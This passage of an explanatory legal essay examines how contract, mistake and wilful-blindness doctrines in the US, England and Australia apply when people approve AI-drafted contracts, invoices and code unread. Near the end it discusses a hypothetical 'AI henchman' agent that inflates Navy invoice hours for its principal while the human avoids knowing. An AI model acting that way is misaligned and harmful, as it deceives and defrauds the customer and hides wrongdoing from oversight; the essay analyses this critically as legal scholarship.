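# Signing Without Reading: Human Approval of AI-Drafted Documents and Actions

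## What does a signature do, and what changes when an AI writes what is signed?

A signature is a mark with which a person adopts a document as their own act. It may be ink, a typed name, a click on a button or a line in an approval log. For most business purposes, the law of the United States, England and Australia gives the electronic kinds the same effect as ink. In the last few years, AI agents have begun to draft contracts, court filings, messages to patients and computer code. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person then approves the result, often without knowing what is in it. This person is the signer, or approver, whose signature, click or recorded approval lets the document or action take effect.

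Suppose a purchasing manager at a machinery company has to approve forty supplier contracts that an AI agent has drafted from the company's template. She reads the first few, finds no problems, glances at the names and prices on the rest, and has approved all forty about four hours later. The template includes a liability cap, which limits how much the company can owe the supplier if something goes wrong. One of the drafts instead caps what the supplier can owe the company, at $50,000. Eight months later, a faulty batch of parts from that supplier shuts down a production line, and the company loses $2 million.

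The contract very probably binds the company, because contract law in all three countries generally holds people to what they sign whether or not they read it (the duty to read). Nobody at the company knew about the reversed cap, since the manager had not read the clause and no colleague had written it. That hardly helps the company in its dispute with the supplier, but many other rules, including those on fraud, depend on what someone knew or believed. Those rules are hard to apply when no human wrote the document and the person who approved it was not paying attention.

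Somebody also has to answer for the $1,950,000 that the company cannot recover. It could be the manager, whoever connected the agent to the contract queue without a second check, or the firm that sold the software. If it is none of them, the company bears the loss. Careful reading might not have saved the money, since people who check long runs of nearly identical documents miss things even when they try. Holding the manager responsible may make the next manager read if most careful readers would have caught the clause, but if most would have missed it, this manager is there mainly to take the blame. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on how institutions can keep up with AI output, recalls Madeleine Elish's term for a person in that position, a "moral crumple zone", which means someone who absorbs responsibility without having real control.

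### The jobs of a signature

A signature identifies the signer and shows that they agreed. Having to sign also makes people pause before they commit themselves. On some documents, the signer also vouches for the content, for example that the figures are right or that the cited cases exist. When people signed a single sheet in ink, these functions tended to occur together, so there was little reason to distinguish them.

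The standard account of why the law requires formalities comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's 1941 article "Consideration and Form". The article discusses consideration, the common-law requirement that a promise be part of an exchange before a court will enforce it, along with older devices such as the wax seal. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter in a free American contracts casebook, lists four functions from the article: evidentiary, cautionary, deterrent and channeling. Fuller treated caution and deterrence as one function, and three are enough for signatures. A form provides evidence that the agreement exists. It slows down people who are about to act without thinking, as melting wax and pressing a seal into it must have done. It also channels, giving people a recognised way to make a promise legally effective, so that a judge can tell a binding document from a draft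 by looking at it.

The purchasing manager's click serves two of these functions very well. It is better evidence than an ink signature because the log records the account, the minute and the exact version of the text, though not who actually clicked. It also serves the channeling function perfectly, since the click marks the point at which the draft becomes a contract. But it does almost nothing to caution the manager, because the fortieth click takes a second and feels the same as the one before.

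Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, credits Fuller with coming closer to modern policy analysis than anyone before him, but finds that he underplayed the conflict among the factors he identified. Approval software is an example of this conflict. Its designers remove friction so that business moves and every step leaves a record, but that friction made people pause.

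Fuller's list doesn't include vouching, because he was writing about promises, which are not true or false. But much of what AI now drafts must above all be true, so we need to ask what kind of signature a document carries.

### Assent, certification and authorisation

A person who signs a contract agrees to its terms. She does not claim to have read them or to think them wise, so signing without reading them is not a lie, though it may be foolish.

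When people certify a document, they make a statement about it by signing, so the inattention that is merely risky with a contract is a wrong in itself. A lawyer who signs a filing in a United States federal court certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into what it contains. The chief executive and finance chief of an American listed company certify, among other things, that they have reviewed the periodic report they are signing. If they haven't opened the report, that statement is false, even if every number in the report is correct.

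Other approvals authorise an action. Familiar examples are payments, but they also include approving a command that a coding agent has proposed running on a company's servers, or a code merge, the step that adds a proposed change (a "pull request") to the software a team shares. No counterparty is agreeing to anything and there may be no statement that could be false, so what matters is the effect, which can be immediate. The two companies could have amended the reversed liability cap during the eight months it sat in a file, but a command that deletes a database leaves no such interval. This kind of approval also no longer has to come from a person. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published in late November, the company's model Claude can review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. For those merges, the human decision is the policy,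 which was written before the code existed.

One click can be more than one of these. When the manager approved the contract, she authorised the system to send it and assented on the company's behalf. Her colleagues in the legal department may well have also taken her approval as certification that somebody had checked the draft, although the button's label didn't refer to checking. Such misunderstandings arise easily because each side can be reasonable. The manager thinks the draft was already checked through the template and the software, while the lawyers think she checked it herself.

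### How much AI now drafts

People signed things unread long before language models, so part of what AI changes is the quantity. The increase has gone furthest in code. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from Anthropic's filing to go public that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The filing describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing the work. It does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or give the share of generated code that goes into use without human edits. Anthropic also sells the tool it is describing. But even if the increase were only tenfold, nobody reads ten times as fast as they did in 2024.

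Estimates of AI use in legal work depend heavily on what the survey asked. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) covers a November report from Best Lawyers, which ranks law firms. Among American firms with 20 or more lawyers, 28% say they have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. At firms with 150 or more lawyers, the figure is 56%, up from 23%. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) covers a survey of law school alumni in which just over half of that year's graduates reported using AI regularly at work. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports 94% adoption among 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom, but LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, and "adoption" is a low standard. None of these figures measures how many documents AI drafts, but they make it likely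 that a lawyer at a large American firm now regularly signs text first drafted by AI.

### What changes when an AI writes the draft

Until recently, a person had to write every contract, or at least assemble it from existing clauses. Someone who writes a liability cap has to decide whose liability it limits. So even if the signer didn't understand the text, someone in the organization probably had. Yoskovitz (2026) makes this point about business documents in *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*: "the cost of writing forced you to decide what mattered". Writing didn't always force these decisions, since offices have always reused templates that nobody fully understood. But an AI agent can take forty contracts from template to final text without anyone having thought about the liability clause.

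InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's code now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. For decades, large programs have been too big for any one person to understand in full, but now a given part may never have had a human author who understood it. Relying on AI to write code may also weaken people's ability to review it. In research on its own staff, Anthropic found that some employees worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, because fast and easy output gives them less reason to take the time to learn.

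The second change is that volume outgrows reading time. Naito puts this as an inequality. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one takes at the proper depth, and C the reviewer time available. Review can be real only if

V × L ≤ C.

A 6,000-word supplier contract takes 24 minutes just to read at 250 words a minute. Forty contracts of that length take sixteen hours, and the purchasing manager had four. Her coverage, C divided by V × L, was a quarter. She could read ten contracts properly and approve thirty unread, or give each one six minutes. Either way, all forty approvals look the same in the log, so nobody checking it later can tell which contracts she read.

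In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic processes more contracts as it adopts AI tools, and that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses the study's breakdown, which assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week of agent output would take a person 26 hours to read in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week. These hours overstate what a signer would have to read, because not everything an agent writes is a draft for approval. Anthropic is also about as heavy a user of AI as exists. But the hours include no time for thinking about the text.

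More reviewers would help, but perhaps not for long. If the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there was at the start. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. It is also meant for places where anyone may submit, such as the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, in a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. The machinery company, by contrast, decides how many contracts its own agent drafts in an afternoon and could limit the number to ten.

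The third change is that language models produce clean text whether or not the content is right. Typing errors, clumsy sentences or a defined term that changed halfway through used to suggest that the drafter had been careless, which gave a hurried reader some idea of where to look harder. Psychologists have also found, as Naito notes, that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. In the LexisNexis report, Bhavisa Patel of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland warns against treating AI work as reliable because it looks polished. The risk is serious in contracts. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, points out that exact language and minor details can govern what an agreement means. For example, swapping "Supplier" and "Customer" can reverse a liability cap without making the sentence read any worse.

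Senior people have always signed what juniors drafted, and many partners at law firms read those drafts no more closely than the manager read hers. But the junior had been through the text at least once and could explain a strange clause, and a decent junior would point out which clause was worrying. An agent can do something like this if someone sets it up to, but its explanation is more text to check, and its warnings are not always well judged. One engineer in the Anthropic study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared agents' requests for attention to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. After a year or so of working with a junior, the partner also knew roughly which mistakes to expect and how often.

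A model can also repeat the same error in every file it works on. *Artificial Incompetence?* tested ChatGPT by having it advise various invented clients on a standard commercial lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often, and to a smaller degree, to individuals than to companies and nonprofits. The test was small and used an earlier model. But someone approving one lease at a time would have almost no way to notice a slant like this, because each piece of advice could look fine on its own.

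By late 2026 an agent's draft may often be better than a junior's, and a partner who had to sign one of the two unread might sensibly choose the agent's. But a signature on a junior's draft rested on the junior having read it first, and there are now fewer juniors to do that, at least where AI use is heaviest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires.

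## Is a person bound by a document signed without reading it?

A person who signs a document without reading it is usually bound by it. The standard English statement of this rule comes from *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934). The owner of a café in Llandudno, Wales, agreed to buy a cigarette machine and signed a form headed "Sales Agreement" without reading it. When the machine didn't work properly and she sued, the sellers relied on a clause in very small print that excluded every implied promise about its quality. She lost, and Lord Justice Scrutton held that, unless there has been fraud or misrepresentation, a contract binds the person who signs it and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

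Seventy years later, the High Court of Australia considered the rule in a bigger case, *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004). Richard Thomson, a wholesaler of medical supplies, hired the carrier Finemores to store flu vaccine in Sydney and deliver it to the customers of another company, Alphapharm. Richard Thomson's operations manager signed Finemores' credit application without reading the conditions on the back, although a line directly above his signature asked him to read them. One of the fifteen conditions freed Finemores from liability for loss or damage, even if its own negligence caused it. Two consignments of 28,160 doses each got too cold, the customers rejected them, and Alphapharm won A$683,061.86 at trial.

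The trial judge thought Finemores should have done more to draw attention to such a drastic clause. The High Court disagreed and dismissed the claim. When terms are on a railway ticket or some other unsigned paper, courts ask whether the customer had fair notice, because they need some evidence that the customer agreed, which a signature would provide. Alphapharm itself had signed nothing, but it lost its claim because it had left the arrangements to another company, Richard Thomson, whose manager signed without turning the page over.

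The rule exists because other people rely on signatures. According to the High Court, someone who signs a contract conveys that they have either read and approved it or are willing to be bound by whatever it says. Finemores had no way of knowing which. Third parties who later handle the document, such as a lender, know even less. What the signer privately understood therefore doesn't count, and the court criticised the trial for spending so much time on it.

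This reasoning applies regardless of who wrote the document. A supplier who receives a contract drafted by an AI agent sees the same text and the same approval as if a lawyer had drafted it. The signer is bound even without a real chance of understanding the text. The High Court cites an English case of 1878 in which a drover who could not read signed a railway's contract for the transport of his employer's cattle. The exclusion clause bound the employer as if he had signed the contract himself without reading it. A company that gives a manager four hours for forty contracts is unlikely to be treated better.

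Ticking a box has the same effect as signing, at least in New South Wales. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a dispute there between a supplier, Gispac, and the jeweller Michael Hill, whose employee had signed three online agreements and ticked a box next to a link to Gispac's terms. The terms bound Michael Hill even though they included exclusivity, a minimum annual volume and a fee for any shortfall, none of which was customary.

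### The American duty to read

American courts reach much the same result, but they describe it as a duty to read or presume "conclusively" that a signer knows what the document contains. *Is There a “Duty to Read”?* (Knapp, 2015) objects to calling it a duty because nobody can sue a person for failing to read, and the signer usually owes the other side nothing at the moment of signing. It also objects to the conclusive presumption as a legal fiction, since the court treats as true something that everyone involved may know to be false.

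He compares the duty to read with another so-called duty in contract law, the duty to mitigate, which requires the victim of a broken contract to take reasonable steps to limit the loss. A victim who makes a reasonable effort and fails still recovers in full. If the duty to read worked the same way, a manager who had carefully checked ten contracts out of forty might get some credit for it, but under the current rule she gets none.

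Knapp's more serious objection is to the argument from reliance. The drafter of a contract can rely on a signature only in good faith. If the signer claims that the drafter lied to her or knew that she was mistaken, that good faith is in dispute, and a court that refuses to hear her because the drafter relied on her signature assumes the answer. The remaining justification is efficiency. Courts accept that some people with honest claims will lose, because it would cost too much to let every signer argue about what she had read. Knapp would keep only a "presumption of knowing assent", which should not shield wrongdoing or rule out relief for mistake.

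This criticism is persuasive for consumers who sign a form that a large company has drafted, but less persuasive for the purchasing manager. Knapp accepts that the reliance argument is strongest where the signer knew she was making a contract and the other side did nothing wrong. Here the supplier didn't even write the text, but relied on a document that the manager's own company had produced.

### When someone describes the document wrongly

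The most useful exception is misrepresentation. In *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), an English case, a customer brought a white satin wedding dress to be cleaned, and the shop assistant asked her to sign a "receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said, in effect, that the cleaners would not accept liability for certain risks, such as damage to the beads and sequins. The paper actually excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal held that the cleaners could not rely on the clause, even though the assistant had made an honest mistake. Lord Justice Denning went further than his colleagues and suggested that a business could mislead customers just by handing over such a paper as if it were an ordinary receipt.

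American courts are less generous to signers. As Knapp describes the cases, a signer who knows that she is signing a contract often cannot get out of it even if the other side lied to her, because a court will hold that nobody can reasonably rely on a statement that the document contradicts. She is even less likely to get out of it if the other side made an honest mistake.

More and more people now sign after reading an AI summary, so it matters who supplied the summary. Suppose the manager's own software had summarized the contract as capping her company's liability, when it actually capped the supplier's. The supplier has not misrepresented anything. The Singapore Court of Appeal gave a similar hypothetical in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about automated trading. If B tells A a falsehood and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who knew nothing about it, the contract between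 A and C stands. The manager's company might have a claim against the software's seller, but that depends on its contract with the seller.

If the summary came from a button on the supplier's own contracting website, the case is very close to *Curtis*, with the software in place of the shop assistant. The supplier chose to explain its terms and the explanation was wrong. In England, its honesty would be no defence. The supplier would probably point to a notice warning that summaries may contain errors. A prominent warning could well prevent the false impression on which the customer's case depends, but one buried in the website's terms of use should do much less. In the United States, the supplier would also argue that the customer could have read the contract. If an independent signing platform produced the summary, the signer is in roughly the same position as with her own tool, unless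 the supplier had some hand in the summary or knew it was wrong.

### "Not my deed"

A person who signs something completely different from what she thinks she is signing can raise the old plea of non est factum ("it is not my deed"). If it succeeds, the document is void, even against innocent third parties, which is why courts interpret the plea narrowly.

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Gallie v Lee* (1970). Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, wanted to give her house to her nephew. His business associate, Lee, put a document in front of her. She had broken her glasses, so she asked what it was. Lee told her it was a deed of gift to the nephew, and she signed it. The document transferred the house to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid. Lee then borrowed £2,000 from a building society against the house and defaulted. The trial judge declared the transfer void, but the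 Court of Appeal reversed that decision and the House of Lords upheld the reversal. The building society had relied on her signature on what was obviously a legal document when it lent the money.

*Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, also reported as *Gallie v Lee*, confines the plea of *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") to people who cannot read because they are blind or illiterate, or who through no fault of their own cannot understand the document without an explanation. *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Steed* (1993) requires even these people to prove that they acted responsibly and carefully in their circumstances. In *Saunders*, Lord Reid would refuse the plea to anyone who signs without taking the trouble to find out at least the document's general effect. The difference between the document and what the signer believed it to be must also be radical.

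A signer's carelessness defeats the plea because a third person has usually wronged both the signer and the party relying on the document, and only the signer could have prevented it. Mrs Gallie could have waited for new glasses before signing, but the building society could not have known what Lee had told her.

Non est factum is almost useless to someone who approves AI drafts unread. The manager knew she was approving supplier contracts, and a supplier contract with one clause reversed is still a supplier contract. If the agent had put a personal guarantee in the queue, the difference might be radical enough, but she would still have signed without looking. The plea seems more promising for a blind person whose reading software describes a guarantee as a delivery receipt, since it began with people who relied on someone else to read a deed to them. Even then, a court would ask why the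 signer trusted the software with such an important document.

### Mistakes and surprising terms

The law holds a signer to her signature to protect the other side's reasonable belief that she agreed. That reason does not apply if the other side knows that she did not agree, but her mistake has to be about what the contract provides. The Singapore Court of Appeal explains this with an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The trainer had to take the oats even if the farmer knew that the trainer was mistaken about their age. He could refuse them only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

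This distinction can be harsh. In a 2008 English case, a company settled its claim over the late unloading of a ship for too little because its employee thought the unloading had finished on 13 October. It had actually finished on 24 October. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing. The court upheld the settlement because the date was not one of its terms.

A reversed liability cap passes this test, since it is itself a term. The legal effect depends on the country. In England, if the other side knew of the mistake, there is generally no contract on the terms as written. Australian courts treat the contract as valid until a court sets it aside, and look for something closer to sharp practice than knowledge alone. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), a landowner agreed to sell about ten acres for $15,000, thinking the price was $15,000 an acre. She escaped the sale because the buyer believed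 that she was mistaken and set out to keep her from finding out. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists that kind of concealment among the few ways out of a signed contract. American courts also consider whether the other side hid the problem, and may treat its silence as equivalent to fraud.

The law is sometimes gentler on signers when a standard form contains a term that nobody would expect. Under section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, the signer is not bound by a term in a standard form if the other party has reason to believe that she would not have agreed had she known it was there. The Ontario Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978). A man in a hurry at an airport paid extra for full damage cover and signed the rental form in front of a clerk who could see that he hadn't read it. The small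 print withdrew the cover if he had drunk any alcohol. The court refused to enforce that clause because the company had taken no reasonable steps to point it out.

The High Court of Australia rejected a general requirement of this kind because it saw no clear way to tell which terms are unusual enough, and because legislation already lets courts relieve hardship in individual cases. In the United States, Knapp finds that the related doctrine of reasonable expectations rarely succeeds outside insurance. These rules also protect people who sign someone else's form. A customer could argue that it isn't bound by a strange clause that a supplier's AI agent inserted into the supplier's standard terms. The machinery company would have a much weaker argument because it sent out its own form.

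Courts can also correct the text, which English lawyers call rectification and Americans call reformation. They can do this when the document fails to record what both sides had agreed, traditionally because a clerk copied it wrongly. An English court can also rectify a contract when only one side was mistaken, if the other knew of the mistake and said nothing. A party who didn't read the document can still have it corrected, since errors of this kind usually go unnoticed because nobody read closely enough.

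This exception suits AI drafting best, because an agent that turns agreed terms into a contract does the clerk's job. But the company needs convincing proof of what *both* sides intended, and its template and instructions to the agent show only what the company wanted. An email in which the supplier accepts the terms is much stronger evidence.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

A contract can bind a company even if nobody clicks to approve it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract for the parties who use them even if no individual knew of or reviewed the resulting terms. If the machinery company had let its agent send out all forty contracts without approval, it would very probably be bound to the same extent.

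In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model statute on automated contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the statute, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to perform them, even when the outcome was unexpected.

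An optional article softens the result. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn what language models get wrong, because a company that knows its agent sometimes swaps the parties' names can reasonably expect a reversed clause now and then. The article covers actions "carried out by an automated system", so once a manager has approved a draft, the supplier can argue that sending it was her action and not the system's. The company might therefore lose a defence through an unread approval that it would have had with no approval at all.

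The drafters considered adding a rule on what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges. The Singapore Court of Appeal had already considered the question in a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, which traded on it through software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and accidentally cut off its own program from outside market prices. That program placed most of the orders that kept the market going, so orders gradually ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

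B2C2 offered the best price available. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the software to use if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep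 the software running and never seriously expected a trade at that price. The mistake also had to be about a term of the customers' contracts with B2C2, and their assumption that the exchange would work properly was not such a term. B2C2 won on breach of contract.

Critics of the trial decision, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that it is enough for the programmer to foresee the type of mistake and design the program to exploit it. That test works for deterministic software like B2C2's, in which the same input always produces the same output, but it works badly for a language model, because nobody programmed the agent to reverse a liability cap and its developers had never heard of the supplier. The judgment also mentions the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which seems a better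 test when an AI agent made the contract. However, the decision doesn't bind courts in England, Australia or the United States, and they may well take a different approach.

### The reversed liability cap

Suppose first that nobody at the supplier noticed the cap. The machinery company's manager approved the draft and a sales manager at the supplier signed it, both without reading the clause. The contract binds both companies. The supplier didn't misdescribe anything, the machinery company's manager was right about what kind of document it was, and the supplier knew of no mistake. The surprising term was also in the machinery company's own form. In England, the machinery company could try the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets a court disregard an unreasonable limit on a seller's liability for defective goods, but it would be in the awkward position of calling a limit from its own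 draft unreasonable.

The remaining option is rectification. If the two companies had settled the terms by email beforehand, capping the machinery company's liability but not the supplier's, a court could restore those terms. If they had discussed only price and delivery dates, there is no earlier agreement on liability to restore, and the machinery company recovers $50,000 of its $2 million.

If the supplier's lawyer did read the clause, that alone proves little. Suppliers often ask for such caps, and a lawyer who finds one in a customer's draft may think the customer is being generous. The mistake is less obvious than a price 250 times the market rate. The company has to show that the supplier knew the clause was a mistake. Last year's contract would help if its cap was the other way round, and an internal message such as "they've got this backwards, don't mention it" would probably decide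 the case. Deliberately avoiding the question would also count as knowledge, at least on the Singapore court's approach. If only the supplier's review software flagged the clause and nobody opened its report, the result would depend on whether the software's output counts as the supplier's knowledge.

Even with that proof, the company should choose its remedy carefully. If the court holds that there was never a contract, the supplier's promises about the quality of the parts disappear along with the cap. The cleaners in *Curtis* argued similarly that if the customer undid her contract, she would have none to sue on. Denning replied that she could still sue for negligence, but a negligence claim for a stopped production line is much harder to win than one for a stained dress. Rectification avoids this problem because it corrects the cap and leaves the contract in place, so the company can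 claim the whole $2 million.

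## When does choosing not to look count as knowing?

The duty to read binds the machinery company to the reversed cap even though nobody there knew about it. Fraud, however, depends on the speaker's state of mind. The US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) draws on a definition from the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), under which the speaker must have made a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". Many civil penalties and most crimes of dishonesty also depend on what a person knew. Someone who approves documents without reading them therefore seems to have a good defence, which seems stronger the less she reads.

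Courts have long refused to accept ignorance as a defence from people who chose not to know. These people are hard to distinguish from those who were merely busy or trusting.

The supplier contracts contained no false statement, so a different document makes a better example. Suppose the machinery company also repairs pumps for the US Navy and charges by the hour. An AI agent drafts the invoices from the technicians' time logs, and a billing manager approves them. One invoice charges for 400 hours of one technician's work over two weeks, when he worked 40. Two weeks contain only 336 hours, so anyone who looked would have seen the problem. The billing manager approved the invoice without looking at it, and the Navy paid.

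### From carelessness to knowledge

The billing manager was negligent if she never considered that the invoice might be wrong but should have. She was reckless if she knew of a substantial risk that it was wrong and approved it anyway, without a good reason to take that risk. She was wilfully blind if she thought it was very probably wrong and made sure not to find out. She had actual knowledge if she saw the 400 hours and knew the true figure.

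The steps differ in how likely she thought the error was and in what she did about it. American courts speak of a "substantial" risk for recklessness and a "high probability" for wilful blindness, but they generally avoid quantifying either. Negligence alone is not fraud in any of the three countries, however much the customer loses.

### Wilful blindness in the United States

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By Jewell's account, a stranger named Ray approached him in a Tijuana bar and offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell knew the car had a secret compartment behind the rear seat, but he testified that he didn't know there was marijuana in it. The compartment held 110 pounds. The trial judge told the jury it could still convict him if his ignorance came "solely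 and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not completely certain of. It also expected drug couriers to exploit any rule that rewarded them for not looking.

Judge Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues dissented because the instruction left out how likely the driver thought it was that the car contained drugs. They argued that deciding not to look is not enough to count as knowing. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. Even if the child firmly intends to carry it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

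The Supreme Court included that missing element when it set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products don't usually carry American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. The Court could think of no reason for withholding this information except to be able to deny knowledge later.

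To be wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, a person must

1. subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected both parts of that standard, since a known risk may be small and an indifferent person makes no effort to stay ignorant. The ruling helps most people who approve AI drafts unread, because they can fairly be described as indifferent.

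The second requirement is hard to apply. Pentalpha took an obvious step when it withheld information from its lawyer, but Jewell only left a compartment closed. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction for criminal trials, requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth", which can cover a refusal to open something. Under the same instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

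### The blind eye in England

English lawyers call the same idea blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001), known as *The Star Sea*. A welding torch started a fire in the ship's engine-room workshop, and the master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, the flaps meant to seal off the air.

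The owners won because there was no finding that they suspected either problem. Lord Scott explained, in a passage the Court of Appeal quotes at length in *Bank of India v Morris* (2005), that choosing not to look counts as knowing only if the person has a suspicion that is "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts" and deliberately decides not to confirm it. He warned that if vague unease were enough, gross negligence would become a form of knowledge. The English test is easier on signers than the American one because it requires a targeted suspicion, but harder on them because a decision to do nothing can satisfy it.

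An earlier shipping case is closer to the ordinary approver's situation. In *The Gloria* (1935), Mr Justice Branson distinguished an owner who believes his ship is unseaworthy and refrains from examining it from one who merely fails to take precautions against the possibility. Only the first owner counts as knowing. A manager who knows that AI drafts sometimes contain errors but skips the check is like the second owner.

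Even very poor checking is not in itself dishonest. The liquidators of Stanford International Bank, which was used to run a huge Ponzi scheme, accused HSBC of dishonestly helping the fraud by ignoring warning signs. They didn't allege that any individual at HSBC knew of the fraud or had a targeted suspicion of it. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021) records the trial judge's view that being "very bad at what you should be doing is not dishonesty".

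### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The traditional argument for treating wilful blindness like knowledge is that the wilfully blind person shows the same disregard for others as the person who knows. Suppose one billing manager sees that an invoice is inflated and sends it, while another strongly suspects that it is inflated and asks a colleague to hide the time logs from her. Both are prepared to overcharge the Navy. It would be strange if the second manager could escape punishment by taking a precaution against being caught.

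The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch develops this argument in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He accepts that treating wilful ignorance as knowledge is a fiction, since the wilfully ignorant person doesn't know. He thinks the fiction is justified when the person is as culpable as someone who did know, which is true of some wilfully ignorant people but not all. Their culpability depends largely on how seriously they failed in their duty to inform themselves. This claim is narrower and more defensible than the one in *Jewell*.

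Kennedy had joined the Supreme Court by the time of *Global-Tech*, and he dissented there too. He argued that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so, and that judges should not replace the knowledge a statute requires with something they consider equally bad. He also doubted that deliberate ignorance is always as bad as knowledge. A criminal defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in the witness box may be less culpable than one who knowingly arranges the lie, and perhaps the reason for not looking makes the difference. The High Court of Australia took a similar position in *Pereira v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1988), treating suspicion followed by a failure to inquire as evidence from which a jury may infer actual knowledge, but not as a substitute for it.

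The most practical objection is that the doctrine punishes carelessness as if it were knowledge. A jury that hears about a manager who approved a plainly impossible invoice may conclude that she *must* have suspected something, when she simply wasn't paying attention. The two-part test prevents this only if courts insist on evidence of what she believed. In *Global-Tech*, the instructions to the lawyer provided such evidence. With an approval log, the evidence may be only a click and a timestamp, which are equally consistent with trust, boredom and deliberate avoidance.

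AI agents also let people arrange to stay ignorant before there is anything to suspect. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law on behalf of the people they serve. A sales director could tell an agent to increase revenue from the Navy account and to leave out the details. No false invoice exists yet, so he could hardly think it highly probable that a particular one is false. If the agent then inflates the hours, there may still be no person with the required belief, even if the agent's working notes show what it did. The doctrine may therefore catch too few people in such cases, although Kennedy's worry was that it catches too many.

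### Statutes that ask for less

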